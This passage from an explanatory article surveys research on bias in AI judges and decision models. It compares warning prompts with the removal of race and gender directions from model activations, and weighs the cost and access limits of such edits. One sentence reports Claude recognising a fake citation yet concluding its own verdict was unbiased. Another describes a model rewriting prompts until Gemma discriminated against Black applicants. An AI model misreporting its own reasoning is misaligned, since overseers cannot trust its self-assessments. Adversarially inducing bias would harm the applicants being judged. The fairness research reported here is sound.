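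Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and newer models follow such instructions much better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers and added invented citations to the wrong one. A sentence warning about this kind of cue raised the share of correct choices from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71% to 83% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4 26B. Having the judge criticise its own verdict afterwards worked less well on the citations. Claude often recognised that a citation was fake but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

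The warnings didn't help everywhere, and they made Claude slightly worse at ignoring the order and formatting of the answers. But they show that the prompts in the studies by Nguyen and Tan and by Barzdukas and colleagues are a weak standard for judging internal edits on today's models. Karvonen and Marks's comparison is fairer because they tried four instructions, but their models are also from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have tested removal against a well-written warning on a 2026 judge.

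### When the verdicts already look fair

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that leaving a model alone because it treats groups equally can be a mistake. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant, and they found no difference in approvals. But inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew through almost all the layers.

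The researchers then added that difference to the activations in a middle layer, which reversed nearly all of the decisions. Pushing white applicants towards the Black average changed Gemma's decisions far more than pushing Black applicants towards the white average did. In Qwen2.5-14B, the second push had the larger effect.

These pushes were 5 to 40 times as large as the natural difference between the groups. They show that race could affect the decision, but every application already contains a push of the natural size, and approvals were equal. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt and found versions that made Gemma biased against Black applicants without telling it to be, which is better evidence of danger. Karvonen and Marks produced a gap without an attacker, by including text from a company's careers page in the prompt. Removal might protect against both kinds of prompt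 because it doesn't depend on the wording, though Tripathy and Buckmann didn't test this.

### What removal requires

Running the edit adds little computation. For two traits, it adds about $4d$ multiplications per token to each layer, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. An ordinary layer already performs roughly $12d^2$, so with 5,000 dimensions the increase is less than 0.01%.

The larger obstacle is access to a model's internals. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all showed racial gaps in the hiring study, but the researchers could only change their prompts. An employer that uses such a model has to rely on its provider to make the edit and trust that it was done properly. The alternative is to run an open-weight model, and the largest one in these removal experiments had 27 billion parameters. The study of 29 models examined the internals of one with 72 billion and found that training had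 shifted its representations of gender, race and disability, but it didn't test removal.

Someone also has to decide in advance what to remove. Karvonen and Marks's edits covered two races and two genders. They were not designed to help a disabled candidate, and removing information about disability could hide what an employer needs to know to accommodate that candidate. Each new trait needs its own examples, and each new model needs its own directions, because activations in one model don't correspond to those in another. Further training may also change the directions within a model.

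Simai and colleagues warn that removing too little can give a false sense of protection. The hiring results suggest that an edit can also change more than it should, as when Gemma-3 12B began selecting two thirds of the candidates for interviews. Checking only the gap between groups would miss this. If the clue is a name on a résumé, the developer can delete it and compare the verdicts. But deleting a college that reveals race may also delete a qualification. The developer then has no clean blinded verdict to compare with and needs independent evidence of who was qualified.
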